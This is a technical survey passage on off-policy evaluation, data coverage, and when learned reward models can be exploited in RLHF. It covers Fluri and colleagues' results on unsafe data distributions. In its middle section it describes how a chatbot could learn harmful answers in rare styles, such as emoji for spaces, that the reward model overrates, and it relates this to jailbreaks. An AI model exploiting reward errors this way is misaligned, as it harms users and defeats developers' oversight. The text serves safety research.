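where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector. The data now have to cover only a single direction. Suppose that the reward depends on politeness and length, each in proportion, with length measured from a typical value. Every logged response has politeness 1 and length 0, so the log contains no information about the effect of length. A candidate that alternates between lengths +1 and −1, at politeness 1, still has a known average reward, because the two unknown effects cancel. But the log can't show which of its two responses is better.

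The same formulas work for value functions in an MDP if the linear functions are Bellman complete. Che lists a proof that features spanning every direction are not enough by themselves, even if every policy's value function is linear in them.

This is the most useful kind of coverage for language models, because the number of features can be in the thousands even when the number of possible texts is astronomical. But the coefficient is reliable only if the features are right. If a harmful text has the same features as harmless ones, the log counts as covering it but provides no evidence that it is harmful.

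### Actions that the log never contains

Many systems never take some of their available actions, often because the designers expect those actions to do badly. Sachdeva and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error in importance sampling. On average, the estimate leaves out exactly the reward the candidate would earn from unlogged actions. For example, a candidate evaluated on the careful log might send an unlogged response to the first prompt and acceptable logged responses to the other two. The estimate averages 2/3, which is correct if the unlogged response is harmful but too low by 1/3 if it is acceptable.

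Importance sampling can overrate unlogged actions, as in the earlier numerical example, but it can also underrate them, and the proof of their theorem relies on this. Suppose rewards run from 1 to 2, every logged response earns 1 and every unlogged one earns 2. The estimate is then 1 for a policy that sends only logged responses and 0 for one that sends only unlogged responses, although the second policy is worth 2. Importance sampling therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though it is worse by the full reward range.

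The direction of the mistake depends on where zero lies in the reward range. Sachdeva and colleagues confirmed this with image-classification and credit-card data. When they shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, plain importance sampling learned much worse policies, although the shift doesn't change any policy's regret.

They also found a way to estimate how much of a candidate's behaviour is missing from the log. The expected average weight equals 1 minus the probability that the candidate takes an action the logging policy never takes. If the candidate responds at random and the log is the careful one, each record has weight (1/200)/(1/50) = 0.25, so 75% of the candidate's responses are ones the log never contains. The only logging probabilities needed are those of the recorded actions. The estimate works poorly when actions are rare in the log but not absent. For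 a candidate that never sends the favourite, there is about a 5% chance that 6,000 records of the concentrated log include no match. The average weight would then be 0, as if the log could never contain those responses.

One way to fill the gap is to predict the missing rewards with a model fitted to the logged ones. The remaining error is then the model's average error on the unlogged actions that the candidate takes. The assumption is that the model extrapolates correctly, and the log offers no direct test of that. When Sachdeva and colleagues made their model less accurate by giving it fewer input features, the learned policies got substantially worse. (Their other remedies restrict what the learned policy may do.)

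*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* offers another approach for systems that choose by a fixed rule. If a shop sends a coupon to every customer who scores above 50, customers at 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly identical but are treated differently. Comparing them shows the coupon's effect near the boundary, provided that average rewards change smoothly with the score. To value policies that act far from the boundary, the method also assumes that the difference in reward between any two actions is the same in every state. That assumption may be tolerable for coupons but would be a poor one for a chatbot, where a response that suits one prompt can be nonsense for another.

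### Sharing information between similar actions

Importance sampling is close to the best possible method in the worst case, so large gains have to come from assumptions about how actions resemble one another. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) assume that each action has an embedding, a short description such as a film's genre. They weight each record by how often the candidate policy produces its action's embedding, divided by how often the logging policy does.

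Their small example can be pictured with films and genres. The log shows film B 20% of the time and film C 80%, but never film A. The candidate policy shows A 20% of the time and B 80%. Ordinary weighting gives B a weight of 4 and can't handle A, because A isn't in the log. Each film can belong to any of three genres, with probabilities that differ by film. The genres appear 30%, 45% and 25% of the time in the log, and would appear 45%, 25% and 30% of the time under the candidate. The genre weights are therefore about 1.5, 0.6 and 1.2, and no genre is missing from the log.

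The estimate is right on average if every embedding that the candidate produces occurs in the log and the action affects the reward only through its embedding. The method relies mainly on the second condition, which Saito and Joachims acknowledge is hard to check from logged data. The toy chatbot shows how wrong the estimate can be when that condition fails. Suppose every prompt has a group like the earlier one, with 19 acceptable responses and one harmful one, and the candidate always sends the harmful response. With the uniform log, a tenth of the records fall in that group, each with weight 10, and their average reward is 0.95, so the method estimates the candidate's value as 0.95 when its true value is 0.

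In simulations with 10,000 records, the squared error of ordinary importance sampling rose more than 300-fold as Saito and Joachims increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000. It was 1.4 times the embedding method's error with 10 actions and 12 times with 5,000. The embedding method did even better when they hid 4 of the embedding's 20 components. This violated the second assumption, but the coarser description reduced random error by more than it added bias. On data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, the embedding method beat ordinary importance sampling in about 80% of runs when an automatic procedure chose which components to use. Without that procedure, the two methods did about equally well.

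Later work learns the embeddings, because good ready-made descriptions are often unavailable. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2025) trains them to balance a bound on bias against a bound on variance, while also predicting rewards. But if a log contains no harmful responses of a certain kind, training on it does nothing to separate their embeddings from those of acceptable responses.

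Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, apply the idea to generated text. Their system chooses one of 1,000 keywords to add to a request, and a language model writes a film description. Their method treats a logged description as evidence about similar descriptions, with closer ones counting more. The log therefore only needs to contain something similar to each description the candidate policy would produce. Defining "similar" more broadly reduces random error but increases bias, because the descriptions grouped together may have different rewards.

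In simulations with 1,000 actions, the method did better with 500 records than the alternatives did with 8,000. With a real language model and 50,000 records, it improved the descriptions about five times as much as other methods did on average. However, the method assumes that similar sentences earn similar rewards, and the rewards in that test came from a language-based simulator, which may well score sentences that way. Logged data can also cover a choice among 1,000 keywords far more easily than the full set of possible texts.

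Aouali also applies the shared factors described earlier to learning from a fixed log, without requiring the log to contain every action. He proves that the learned policy's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. He also found that in large action spaces the main obstacle is often optimising the policy, rather than estimating rewards accurately. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that detailed embeddings can reintroduce the variance they were meant to remove. Aouali's guarantee is an average over problems drawn from an assumed distribution, so it doesn't rule out a large shortfall on a particular problem, such as one where a single unlogged response is far worse than the responses it resembles.

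## Testing whether a data distribution leaves room for a high-regret policy

A coverage coefficient describes one policy, but a developer about to train against a learned reward doesn't yet know which policy training will produce. The developer needs a property of the data that ensures that any policy training might produce is acceptable. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) define such a property and work out when a data distribution has it. They prove that no data distribution has it if there are enough separate ways to behave badly.

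### The definition of a safe data distribution

Fluri and colleagues study the usual two stages of training, in which a developer fits a reward model r̂ to data from a distribution D and then trains a policy to maximise r̂. This setup has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, but they prove similar negative results for training that includes one.

For a true reward r, an error level ε and a regret threshold L, the distribution D is safe if every reward model r̂ and policy π̂ that meet conditions 1 and 2 also meet condition 3:

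1. The average of |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| under D is at most ε × (max r − min r).
2. No policy has a higher expected return than π̂ under r̂.
3. The regret of π̂ under the true reward r is below L.

This is a worst case over all reward models with error at most ε. A single reward model that meets condition 1 and leads to a bad policy makes D unsafe, however unlikely fitting is to produce that model. In the toy chatbot with uniform data and ε = 0.01, the reward model can be wrong by the full reward range on six of the 600 pairs. Three such errors are enough to make one harmful response per prompt look as good as the acceptable ones, and a policy that sends those three responses has regret 1. Uniform data are therefore unsafe at this ε for every L.

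Safety is still a weaker requirement than having the reward model rank all policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem that applies when policies can vary continuously and neither the true reward nor the learned reward is constant across them. Under these conditions, a learned reward that doesn't order the policies exactly as the true reward does must reverse the order of some pair. A safe distribution permits such reversals as long as the policy that the learned reward ranks highest has low enough regret.

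The ε in the definition is an average over the whole distribution, which nobody observes, but a larger data set can support a smaller ε. Suppose the developer checks the finished reward model on n fresh records from D and finds no errors. If the model's errors never exceed the reward range and its average error is at least ε, then at least a share ε of records must show some error. The chance of seeing none is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. At that level, 300 error-free records support a claim that the average error is below 0.01, and a million support a claim that it is below 0.000003.

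### Why full support is enough if the error is small enough

The first theorem shows that if D gives positive probability to every state-action pair, then for any L above 0 there is some ε above 0 at which D is safe.

To see why in a one-step problem, let d_min be the smallest probability that D gives to any pair. An error on a pair adds at least d_min times its size to the average, so the errors on all pairs together can add up to at most ε × (max r − min r) / d_min. Now compare the best policy π\* with the policy π̂ that training returns. Writing d\* and d̂ for their occupancies,

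J(π\*) − J(π̂) = sum of (d\* − d̂) × r ≤ sum of (d\* − d̂) × (r − r̂)

The inequality holds because π̂ does at least as well as π\* under r̂, so the sum of (d\* − d̂) × r̂ is zero or negative, and subtracting it can't lower the total. Occupancies lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The shortfall is therefore at most the total error on all pairs, and it shrinks to zero as ε does.

Fluri and colleagues give an explicit bound for MDPs. D is safe whenever

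ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (max J − min J)/(max r − min r) × d_min × L

The ratio of ranges, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the fraction of the reward range that a policy can control. For the chatbot, this fraction is 1 in the one-step limit where γ is 0, because the best policy earns 1 on every prompt and the worst earns 0. If half of the prompts had only acceptable responses, it would be 0.5.

They also show that the bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The argument above removes the √2 from the one-step bound, and a small example shows that no general bound can improve on that. Suppose there is one prompt, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the rarest response in the data earns 1 − L. Overrating that response by L makes it tie with the best one and adds only d_min × L to the average error, so the distribution is unsafe once ε reaches d_min × L.

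With uniform data on the chatbot's 600 pairs and L = 0.5, the published bound guarantees safety for ε below about 0.0006. By the 3/ε rule, certifying an error that small takes about 5,000 flawless records. But a language model with 10^2,500 possible responses to a prompt has a d_min of at most 10^(−2,500). The theorem still holds, but a developer would need more than 10^2,500 flawless records to certify a small enough error, which is more than anyone could collect.

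The bound is also too cautious, because the rarest pair may not matter. If one acceptable response to the first prompt never appears in otherwise uniform data, d_min is 0 and the theorem no longer applies. The distribution is still safe at L = 0.5 for any ε below 2/599, because a reward model that greatly overrates the missing response only leads the chatbot to send that response, which is acceptable. So full support is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and gaps in the data are dangerous mainly where a bad policy would choose the missing responses.

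### A test for unsafe distributions

Fluri and colleagues' test classifies a data distribution D as unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D gives that policy's support a total probability below ε.

The proof constructs a reward model r̂ under which a high-regret policy π_b is optimal. It sets r̂ equal to the true reward r on every pair outside the support of π_b, and to max r on every pair inside it.

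This reward model is exactly right outside the support, and its error inside the support is at most the full reward range. Its average error, as a share of that range, is therefore at most the support's probability under D, which is below ε.

The bad policy π_b is also optimal under r̂. It never leaves its support, so it receives a learned reward of max r at every step. Since r̂ never exceeds max r, no policy can have a higher learned return. The true reward hasn't changed, so the regret of π_b is still at least L. Conditions 1 and 2 hold and condition 3 fails, so D is unsafe.

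Because the support's probability is strictly below ε, the learned reward on the support can be set slightly above max r. Every policy that sometimes leaves the support then has a lower learned return than π_b, so π_b does not merely tie with good policies. The reward of 1.01 in the earlier example, where the chatbot's regret was 1/3, had this effect.

To use the test, a developer needs only one high-regret policy and an estimate of how often its pairs appear in the data. With ε = 0.01 and a million records, a high-regret policy whose pairs make up clearly less than 1% of the records is enough to show that the data are unsafe. In the toy example with uniform data, a policy that responds harmfully to two prompts and acceptably to the third has three pairs in its support, and their total probability is 3/600. Uniform data are therefore unsafe at L = 0.5 whenever ε is above 0.005. The careful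 chatbot's log gives probability 0 to the pairs of every policy that always responds harmfully, so the log is unsafe for every ε above 0, although a training rule restricted to logged responses would still avoid those policies.

Developers of language models usually measure error on comparisons between responses, because their data are comparisons. This doesn't avoid the problem, because Fluri and colleagues show that the average reward error bounds many common training objectives from above, so a reward model with a small ε also does well on those objectives.

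In the toy example, suppose the reward model overrates one harmful response by 1 on each of two of the three prompts. If the comparisons are between random responses to the same prompt, about 1% of those on an affected prompt include the overrated response. In those comparisons, the predicted preference is off by 23 percentage points. For instance, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer the harmful response to an acceptable one, when the true figure is 27%. Averaged over all three prompts, the prediction error is only about 0.15 percentage points, yet the resulting policy can have regret 2/3.

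### When no data distribution is safe

If there is one known bad policy, the remedy is to collect more data on what it does. This stops working when many bad policies have no state-action pairs in common, because data on one policy do not help with the others.

Suppose there are N policies with pairwise disjoint supports, each with regret of at least L. As with the 200 disjoint policies earlier, at least one support has probability 1/N or less under D. If N is at least 1/ε, that probability is at most ε, and the construction from the previous proof produces a damaging reward model. (The test requires a probability strictly below ε, but the construction also works at exactly ε because the definition allows an error of that size.) This holds for any D, so every data distribution is unsafe.

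At ε = 0.01, 100 disjoint high-regret policies are enough to make every data distribution unsafe, and the toy chatbot has 150 that always respond harmfully. Even if the developer collected only harmful responses and divided them equally among these 150 policies, each would have only 1/150 of the data, or about 0.0067. So no data distribution is safe at ε = 0.01, even for someone who would accept any regret below 1. At L = 0.5, there are 200 disjoint high-regret policies, so no data distribution is safe for any ε of 0.005 or more.

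A set of policies with disjoint supports has at most |A| members, so the corollary applies only if ε is at least 1/|A|. With five actions, the average error must be at least 20% of the reward range, and a developer could reject a reward model that inaccurate. With a million harmful responses to every prompt, an average error of one millionth of the range is enough to make every distribution unsafe.

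For problems like the toy chatbot, one can calculate how well the best possible data distribution would do. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, prompts are equally likely, and each prompt has H harmful responses. For a harmful response to rank highest for a given prompt, the reward model must either overrate one harmful response by 1 or underrate all the acceptable ones by 1. A mixture of the two never produces less error under the data distribution than the lower-error option.

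Under the best data distribution, these two mistakes add the same amount to the average error. This distribution gives each harmful response the same probability as all the acceptable responses to that prompt combined. Making a share L of the prompts go wrong then requires an average error of L/(H + 1), and no other distribution requires more. If ε is at least L/(H + 1), no distribution is safe.

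With H = 150 and L = 1, the limit is 1/151, almost the same value the 150 disjoint policies gave. At L = 0.5, a bad policy has to fail on two of the three prompts, so the limit is (2/3)/151, or about 0.0044. The formula includes the number of harmful responses per prompt, which is extremely large for a language model, but not the number of prompts. A chatbot with a billion prompts would therefore have the same limit if each prompt had 150 harmful responses.

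The best distribution is also very unusual as a data set, since 150/151 of its records are harmful responses, while logs from a well-behaved system contain mostly harmless ones.

### Harmful answers in rare styles

Fluri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that will receive unsafe questions, such as how to build a bomb. The developer trains the reward model to give refusals a high reward and harmful answers a low one. But a harmful answer can come in many styles, such as different languages or a cat emoji in place of every space, so at least one style will be very rare in the training data. The reward model could overrate harmful answers in that style with hardly any increase in its average error, and a chatbot trained on that reward model could then learn to give them.

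The number of styles grows quickly because styles can be combined. Twenty independent yes-or-no stylistic choices, such as whether to rhyme or to write in capitals, give 2^20 = 1,048,576 styles. Each style defines a policy that always writes in that style and gives a harmful answer whenever the question is unsafe. If no text belongs to two styles, these policies have disjoint supports. If each policy also has regret of at least L, every data distribution is unsafe at ε = 0.000001.

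Fluri and colleagues argue that conditions like these are not uncommon. But whether the policies count as high-regret depends on how responses are scored. Suppose 1% of prompts are unsafe, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the chatbot answers all the safe prompts perfectly. Its regret is only 0.01, so the theorem applies only if L is 0.01 or lower.

A developer could instead give a harmful answer a reward of −100. The same chatbot would then have regret of about 0.5. The reward range would also be about 100 times as wide, so a given ε would permit much larger absolute errors on ordinary answers.

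There is some evidence that style is a weak point of reward models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that changing the style of responses exposed more frequent and larger problems in current reward models than controlled changes to prompts did.

### The exact boundary between safe and unsafe

The explicit bound shows that some distributions are safe and the test shows that some are unsafe, but neither settles the cases in between. Fluri and colleagues close the gap for training without a penalty. For any MDP and any L, they prove that there is a matrix M such that D is safe exactly when

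M · D > ε × (max r − min r)

in every row, where D is written as a list of probabilities, one per state-action pair. Each row is one linear constraint on the data.

The constraints are linear because a policy's return is a sum of occupancies times rewards, which makes "π does at least as well as π′" a linear inequality in the rewards. The rewards that make π optimal are those that satisfy this inequality for every π′, so they form a region with flat sides.

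*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such regions to infer rewards from observed behaviour. It also describes each region without comparing π with every other policy. Each state is assigned a value at least as large as the reward of any action there plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If some choice of these values has an average over starting states equal to the return of π, then π is optimal. For the toy chatbot, this replaces eight million comparisons with 600 inequalities and one equation.

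A distribution is unsafe if a reward model with error at most ε lies in the region of some high-regret policy. Only deterministic policies need to be checked, since an optimal stochastic policy is a mixture of optimal deterministic ones, and at least one of those has regret as high as the mixture's.

For each bad deterministic policy, one can then find the smallest average error that makes it optimal by solving a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The minimum always lies at one of finitely many corners of the feasible region. The data distribution determines the weights but doesn't affect the corners. Each corner is a list of errors, one per pair, and becomes a row of M. That row's constraint requires the average of those errors under D to exceed what ε permits.

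For the chatbot at L = 0.5, a high-regret policy is possible only if the reward model is wrong on two prompts. On each, it can overrate one of the 150 harmful responses or underrate all the acceptable ones, which gives 151 options. There are three ways to choose the two prompts, so 3 × 151² = 68,403 constraints are enough. A typical constraint requires the data probabilities of harmful response 7 to the first prompt and harmful response 31 to the second to add up to more than ε. Under uniform data this sum is 2/600 = 1/300, so the distribution is safe exactly when ε is below 1/300.

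| ε under uniform data, with L = 0.5 | Status | Result that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0006 | Safe | Explicit bound |
| 0.0006 to 0.0033 | Safe | Exact constraints |
| 0.0033 to 0.005 | Unsafe | Exact constraints |
| Above 0.005 | Unsafe | Test with one bad policy |

The explicit bound is nearly six times too strict here, mainly because it doesn't take into account that a single error can affect only one prompt in three. The test misses some unsafe cases because it counts all three pairs that the bad policy uses, including one with an acceptable response that already earns the maximum. The reward model doesn't need to be wrong about that pair.

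Because the constraints are linear, the safe distributions also form a convex set, so pooling data from two safe distributions in any proportion gives another safe one. Adding data from an unsafe distribution can make a safe one unsafe, even if every new record is correct. At ε = 0.003, the uniform distribution is safe. If half of the data come instead from the careful chatbot, each harmful pair has probability 1/1,200 and the threshold falls to 1/600, which is below ε, so the mixture is unsafe. The chatbot's records are all about acceptable responses, so they make a low average error easier to reach and allow larger errors on harmful responses.

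In practice, nobody can compute M for a language model. Its entries depend on the true reward, how actions lead to new states, and the set of deterministic policies with regret of at least L. The true reward is what the developer was trying to learn, and there are too many high-regret policies to list. Even the toy chatbot has 6,750,000 of them at L = 0.5. Fluri and colleagues provide an algorithm for computing M, but they expect it to be useful only for theory and small examples.

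### Whether training would find the bad reward model

An unsafe verdict means a damaging reward model can have an error of at most ε, though fitting a reward model won't necessarily produce one. Fluri and colleagues treat fitting and policy optimisation as black boxes, and they acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They suggest their results may help explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. They describe the results as only weak evidence that current training methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

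Even randomly placed errors can cause high regret. Suppose the chatbot's reward model is exactly right on 595 of the 600 pairs and wrong by 1.01 on five pairs picked at random, overrating any harmful responses among them and underrating any acceptable ones. Under uniform data, its error is about 0.0084. There is about a 91% chance that at least two prompts have an overrated harmful response, in which case the policy that maximises the learned reward has regret of at least 2/3. If the same total error were spread evenly over all 600 pairs, each reward would be off by about 0.0084 and the regret would be 0.

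So it matters a great deal whether a reward model makes a few large errors or many small ones, and ε can be the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues compare maximisation, which picks out the large errors, to selective inference, where an analyst uses the same data to choose a finding and to judge its strength.

Policy optimisation may also fail to reach the overrated response. Training usually works by sampling responses from the current model and making the high-scoring ones more likely, so a response that the model almost never writes has little influence. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this holds even if training uses exact averages instead of samples. They compare training on the true reward with training on a learned reward that is wrong only on a certain set of responses. The two resulting policies stay within a distance κ of each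 other (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses) up to training time T, as long as the starting model gives the misjudged responses a total probability of at most

2κ / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest reward error and B is the length of the longest feature vector describing a response. With Δ = B = 1 and κ = 0.01, the starting probability must be below about one in a million for T = 1 and about 4 in 100 billion for T = 2. The proof covers a single prompt and a simple class of policies.

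A harmful answer written with emoji instead of spaces could easily be rare enough to meet that condition for a short training run. But each additional unit of training time makes the condition about 22,000 times stricter, so the guarantee stops applying long before training reaches the maximum that Fluri and colleagues assume.

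## Collecting data for decisions made in sequence

The tests for a safe data distribution take the frequency of each state-action pair as given. When decisions are made in sequence, a data collector usually can't set those frequencies directly. A hospital can't decide to record 500 patients in the sixth week of an unusual treatment, because patients reach that week only through five earlier decisions. The number of episodes needed then depends heavily on who chooses the actions. With a fixed logging policy, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the learner chooses the actions and can react to earlier results, polynomial growth is enough, but the polynomial includes the number of states, which is extremely large for text.

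### A logging policy chosen in advance

Xiao and colleagues study cases where someone must choose the logging policy before collection begins, for example so that the people responsible can approve it. Suppose a learner must get within α of the best return, with probability at least 1 − δ, on every problem with |S| states, |A| actions and H steps. Even with the best logging policy, it needs at least

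|A|^min(|S|−1, H) × ln(1/(4δ)) / (8α²)

episodes. (Average rewards lie between −1 and 1 here, and each observed reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.)

The proof uses a decision problem that works like a combination lock. With 10 actions and 6 steps, the lock has six dials with ten positions each. There is one state per dial, plus a dead end. At each dial, one action leads to the next dial and the other nine lead to the dead end, where nothing more happens. Every reward averages 0 except the one for the correct action at the last dial, which averages either +2α or −2α. Whoever sets the combination knows the logging policy and chooses the action it takes least often at each dial. That action has a probability of at most 1/10, so the policy opens the lock in at most one episode in a million on average.

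The best policy opens the lock if the prize is +2α and leaves it closed if the prize is −2α. A policy that opens the lock with probability p falls short by 2α(1 − p) in the first case and 2αp in the second. For any p, at least one of these shortfalls is α or more, so the learner has to find out which case it is in. Episodes that fail to open the lock look the same in both cases. Because of the noise, distinguishing the two prizes takes an average of at least ln(1/(4δ))/(8α²) openings. With α = δ = 0.05, that is about 80 openings, which take about 80 million episodes. A wrong guess has regret 1, because policies for the lock differ only in how often they open it.

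Even if the prize had no noise and one opening were enough, it would still take about 3 million random episodes to have a 95% chance of getting that opening. A seventh dial would multiply all these figures by ten. The number of states limits the exponent because each dial needs its own state. Four states allow only three dials, which lowers the bound to about 80,000 episodes.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper bound for uniform logging. At step t, any policy's chance of visiting a given state-action pair is at most |A|^t times the uniform policy's chance, because the uniform policy matches each of the t actions with probability 1/|A|. It is then enough to estimate the transition probabilities from the log and compute the best policy for the estimated MDP. When episodes are no longer than the number of states, the number of episodes needed is |A|^H times polynomial factors.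 These include |S|³|A|², which is 34,300 for seven states and ten actions.

Favouring some actions in the log raises the lower bound. Suppose the logging policy takes one action 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. The six actions that open the lock can then each have probability 0.01, which raises the bound from 80 million episodes to 80 trillion. Uniform logging is therefore the best fixed choice without any knowledge of the problem. If only three of the ten actions are known to be ever sensible, logging just those three lowers the bound to about 59,000 episodes.

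Starting from a good logging policy doesn't remove the exponential growth either. Suppose an established treatment plan returns 0.9 on average, and one six-step departure from it returns either 1 or 0.8. The plan is within 0.1 of the best in both cases. To halve that shortfall, the learner has to find out about the departure, which rarely appears in the log. This is a worst case, and a good logging policy does help if the better policy differs from it in only one or two decisions. Xiao and colleagues point out that promising results in offline learning almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic.

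If the goal is the best long-run average reward, no finite number of episodes is enough. A very rare transition might lead to a state that gives a reward at every step from then on. Making that transition rarer doesn't change the long-run average, but makes the transition less likely to appear in the log.

### Choosing actions while learning

A learner that can react to results can solve the lock one dial at a time. It tries actions at the first dial until one advances it to the second, then repeats that action in later episodes while it tries actions at the second dial. The first five dials take at most 45 failed episodes, because after nine failures at a dial the tenth action must be right. At the last dial, the learner has to compare the noisy rewards of ten actions, and trying each about 1,500 times gives 95% confidence. The total is roughly 15,000 episodes instead of 80 million. A few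 dozen episodes of the random log would also reveal the first dial's correct action, but the logging policy would keep choosing at random.

For MDPs in general, Steier says an active learner needs about |S||A|H³/α² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Being able to start from any state helps for a similar reason, because the learner could go straight to the last dial. Xiao and colleagues show that the number of samples then grows roughly in proportion to |S||A|, but they find it hard to imagine collecting data this way without a simulator.

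In reward-free exploration, the learner first explores without any reward function, and must then be able to compute a good policy for whatever reward function it is given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that about H⁵|S|²|A|/α² episodes are enough for arbitrarily many reward functions, as long as α is small. With seven states, ten actions and six steps, there are 10^42 deterministic policies if the choice of action may depend on the step. But if the transition probabilities don't change over time, 490 of them (7 × 10 × 7) determine how often each policy visits each state-action pair. Learning these probabilities well enough gives the value of every policy.

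*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents a method that directly reduces the estimation error for any policy under any reward function. Making this error small enough rules out every high-regret policy at once, as it does with samples that score every policy.

The next table shows how the main factor in each result grows with the number of steps, assuming ten actions and one more state than there are steps. It leaves out constants, logarithms and 1/α².

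| How the data are collected | 6 steps | 12 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed logging policy (lower bound) | 1 million | 10^12 | 10^20 |
| Active learner, one reward function | 15,000 | 225,000 | 1.7 million |
| Active learner, any reward function | 3.8 million | 420 million | 14 billion |

At six steps, the reward-free figure is higher than the fixed-logging figure, so the growth along each row matters more than any single entry.

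### Too many states to count

When there are too many states to visit, a learner can use features instead, but only if they describe enough of the problem. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) studies MDPs where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The number of episodes needed for reward-free learning is then polynomial in d and H, and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. But if only the best policy's value function is linear, Wang proves that reward-free learning can require exponentially many episodes. In that case the features summarise the values under one reward function and may contain little information about where actions lead.

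Learning from a fixed data set is harder still. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that the amount of data needed can be exponential in the number of features, even if the value function is linear, the data give exact rewards and transitions, and the collector uses the best distribution that can be chosen in advance. Xiao and colleagues restate one of the bounds as (1/(1 − γ))^((d−1)/2), which is 10^20 for γ = 0.99 and d = 21 features. Another of Zanette's bounds applies even if every policy's value function is linear and the collector can sample any state-action pair. In that setting, a learner that chooses each query after seeing the previous answers needs only polynomially many queries.

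Even with good coverage, a fixed data set may not be enough, as the results in Che's survey showed. Foster and Krishnamurthy's *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that, for linear functions, the gap between online and offline learning can be arbitrarily large even with a constant number of features.

Many developers have a log and can also collect some new data. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, consider a log that may come from a slightly different environment, such as sales records of an older product. Their method keeps two estimates of how the environment behaves, one from new data only and one from all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable. They prove that the log reduces the loss accumulated while learning if it covers the features well and the two environments are similar enough. Otherwise the method does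 about as well as learning from new data alone. The method requires a known upper limit on how different the environments are.

### Fresh comparisons for language models

Language models are simpler than the lock in one respect, because writing a token just adds it to the text, so only the reward is unknown. But reacting to results helps with the lock because reaching the next dial is a visible sign of progress, and a partial text may not give any such sign. If a reward model is badly wrong about one response out of 10^2,500 and similar responses give no clue to the error, an active search is as hopeless as a random one. Collecting new data can still concentrate the comparisons on responses that the current model writes.

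In practice, developers train a model on the comparisons they have, use it to write pairs of responses, ask people to compare them and train again. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that some developers repeat this weekly, and that the LLaMA 2 project used 1.5 million existing comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

Researchers tested the value of new comparisons on a model with 3 billion parameters, using prompts from a public data set of requests for help. A larger reward model stood in for the human judges. One version trained on 77,000 existing comparisons, and another trained on 25,000 of those plus 52,000 new ones collected in three rounds. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. The starting model had an average reward of 0.27, the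 version trained only on existing comparisons reached 2.15, and the version that included new ones reached 2.67. GPT-4 compared the two trained versions on 100 prompts and preferred the one with new comparisons 42 times and the other 13 times, with 45 ties.

New labels were probably not the main reason for the gain. A third version learned a reward model from existing comparisons, used it to label the language model's own new responses, and reached 2.59 without any new labels from the judge. Responses also became longer over the three rounds, from an average of 161 to 263, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the higher reward. All these scores are averages, so they hardly show whether the model would still give a very bad response to a rare prompt.

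Xiong and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in d known features, about d²/α² new comparisons are enough (times a factor that depends on the reward range), even if the existing data have poor coverage. Each comparison pairs a response from the current best policy with one from a policy chosen to differ from it where the reward is most uncertain. Nobody has an exact measure of that uncertainty for a neural network, so developers use substitutes, such as sampling several responses and using the highest-scoring one in the comparison.

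Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain why a single intermediate round can be so useful. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Collect ratings of responses from the reference model, fit a reward model and train an intermediate policy.
2. Collect ratings of the intermediate policy's responses, refit the reward model on all the data and train the final policy.

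Training penalizes moving away from the reference model, and the penalty is weaker when a parameter η is larger. The first stage needs about η²D² ratings and the second about η/α. Here D² is the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward models on any response, divided by their average squared disagreement on the reference model's responses. The total is therefore the sum of a coverage term and an accuracy term. Earlier analyses, which used other measures of coverage, multiplied the two terms. With a coverage figure of 1,000, η = 1 and α = 0.01, adding gives about 1,100 ratings and multiplying gives 100,000 or more, ignoring constants and logarithms.

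The first stage only has to bring every reward error below about 1/η. The penalty then keeps any response from being more than about 55 times as likely under the final policy as under the intermediate one. The second stage's data therefore cover the final policy well, even if the reference model covers it poorly.

The first stage can still require an infeasible amount of data. If a reward model can be wrong about one state-action pair and right about all others, D² is at least 1 divided by the probability of that pair. This bound is 600 for the toy chatbot with uniform logging, but at least 10^2,500 for a language model with that many responses. D² is small only if errors on rare responses would also show up on common ones. When the data are comparisons instead of ratings, the data needed for both stages grows by a further factor of e^B, where B is the reward range. This factor is about 22,000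 for B = 10.

The penalty also makes collecting data from a good current model a form of exploration. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that a policy whose value under the penalised objective is close to the best must also cover the best policy. Without a penalty this can fail, since a policy that always sends the second-best response may be almost as good as the best policy but never produce data on the best response's reward.

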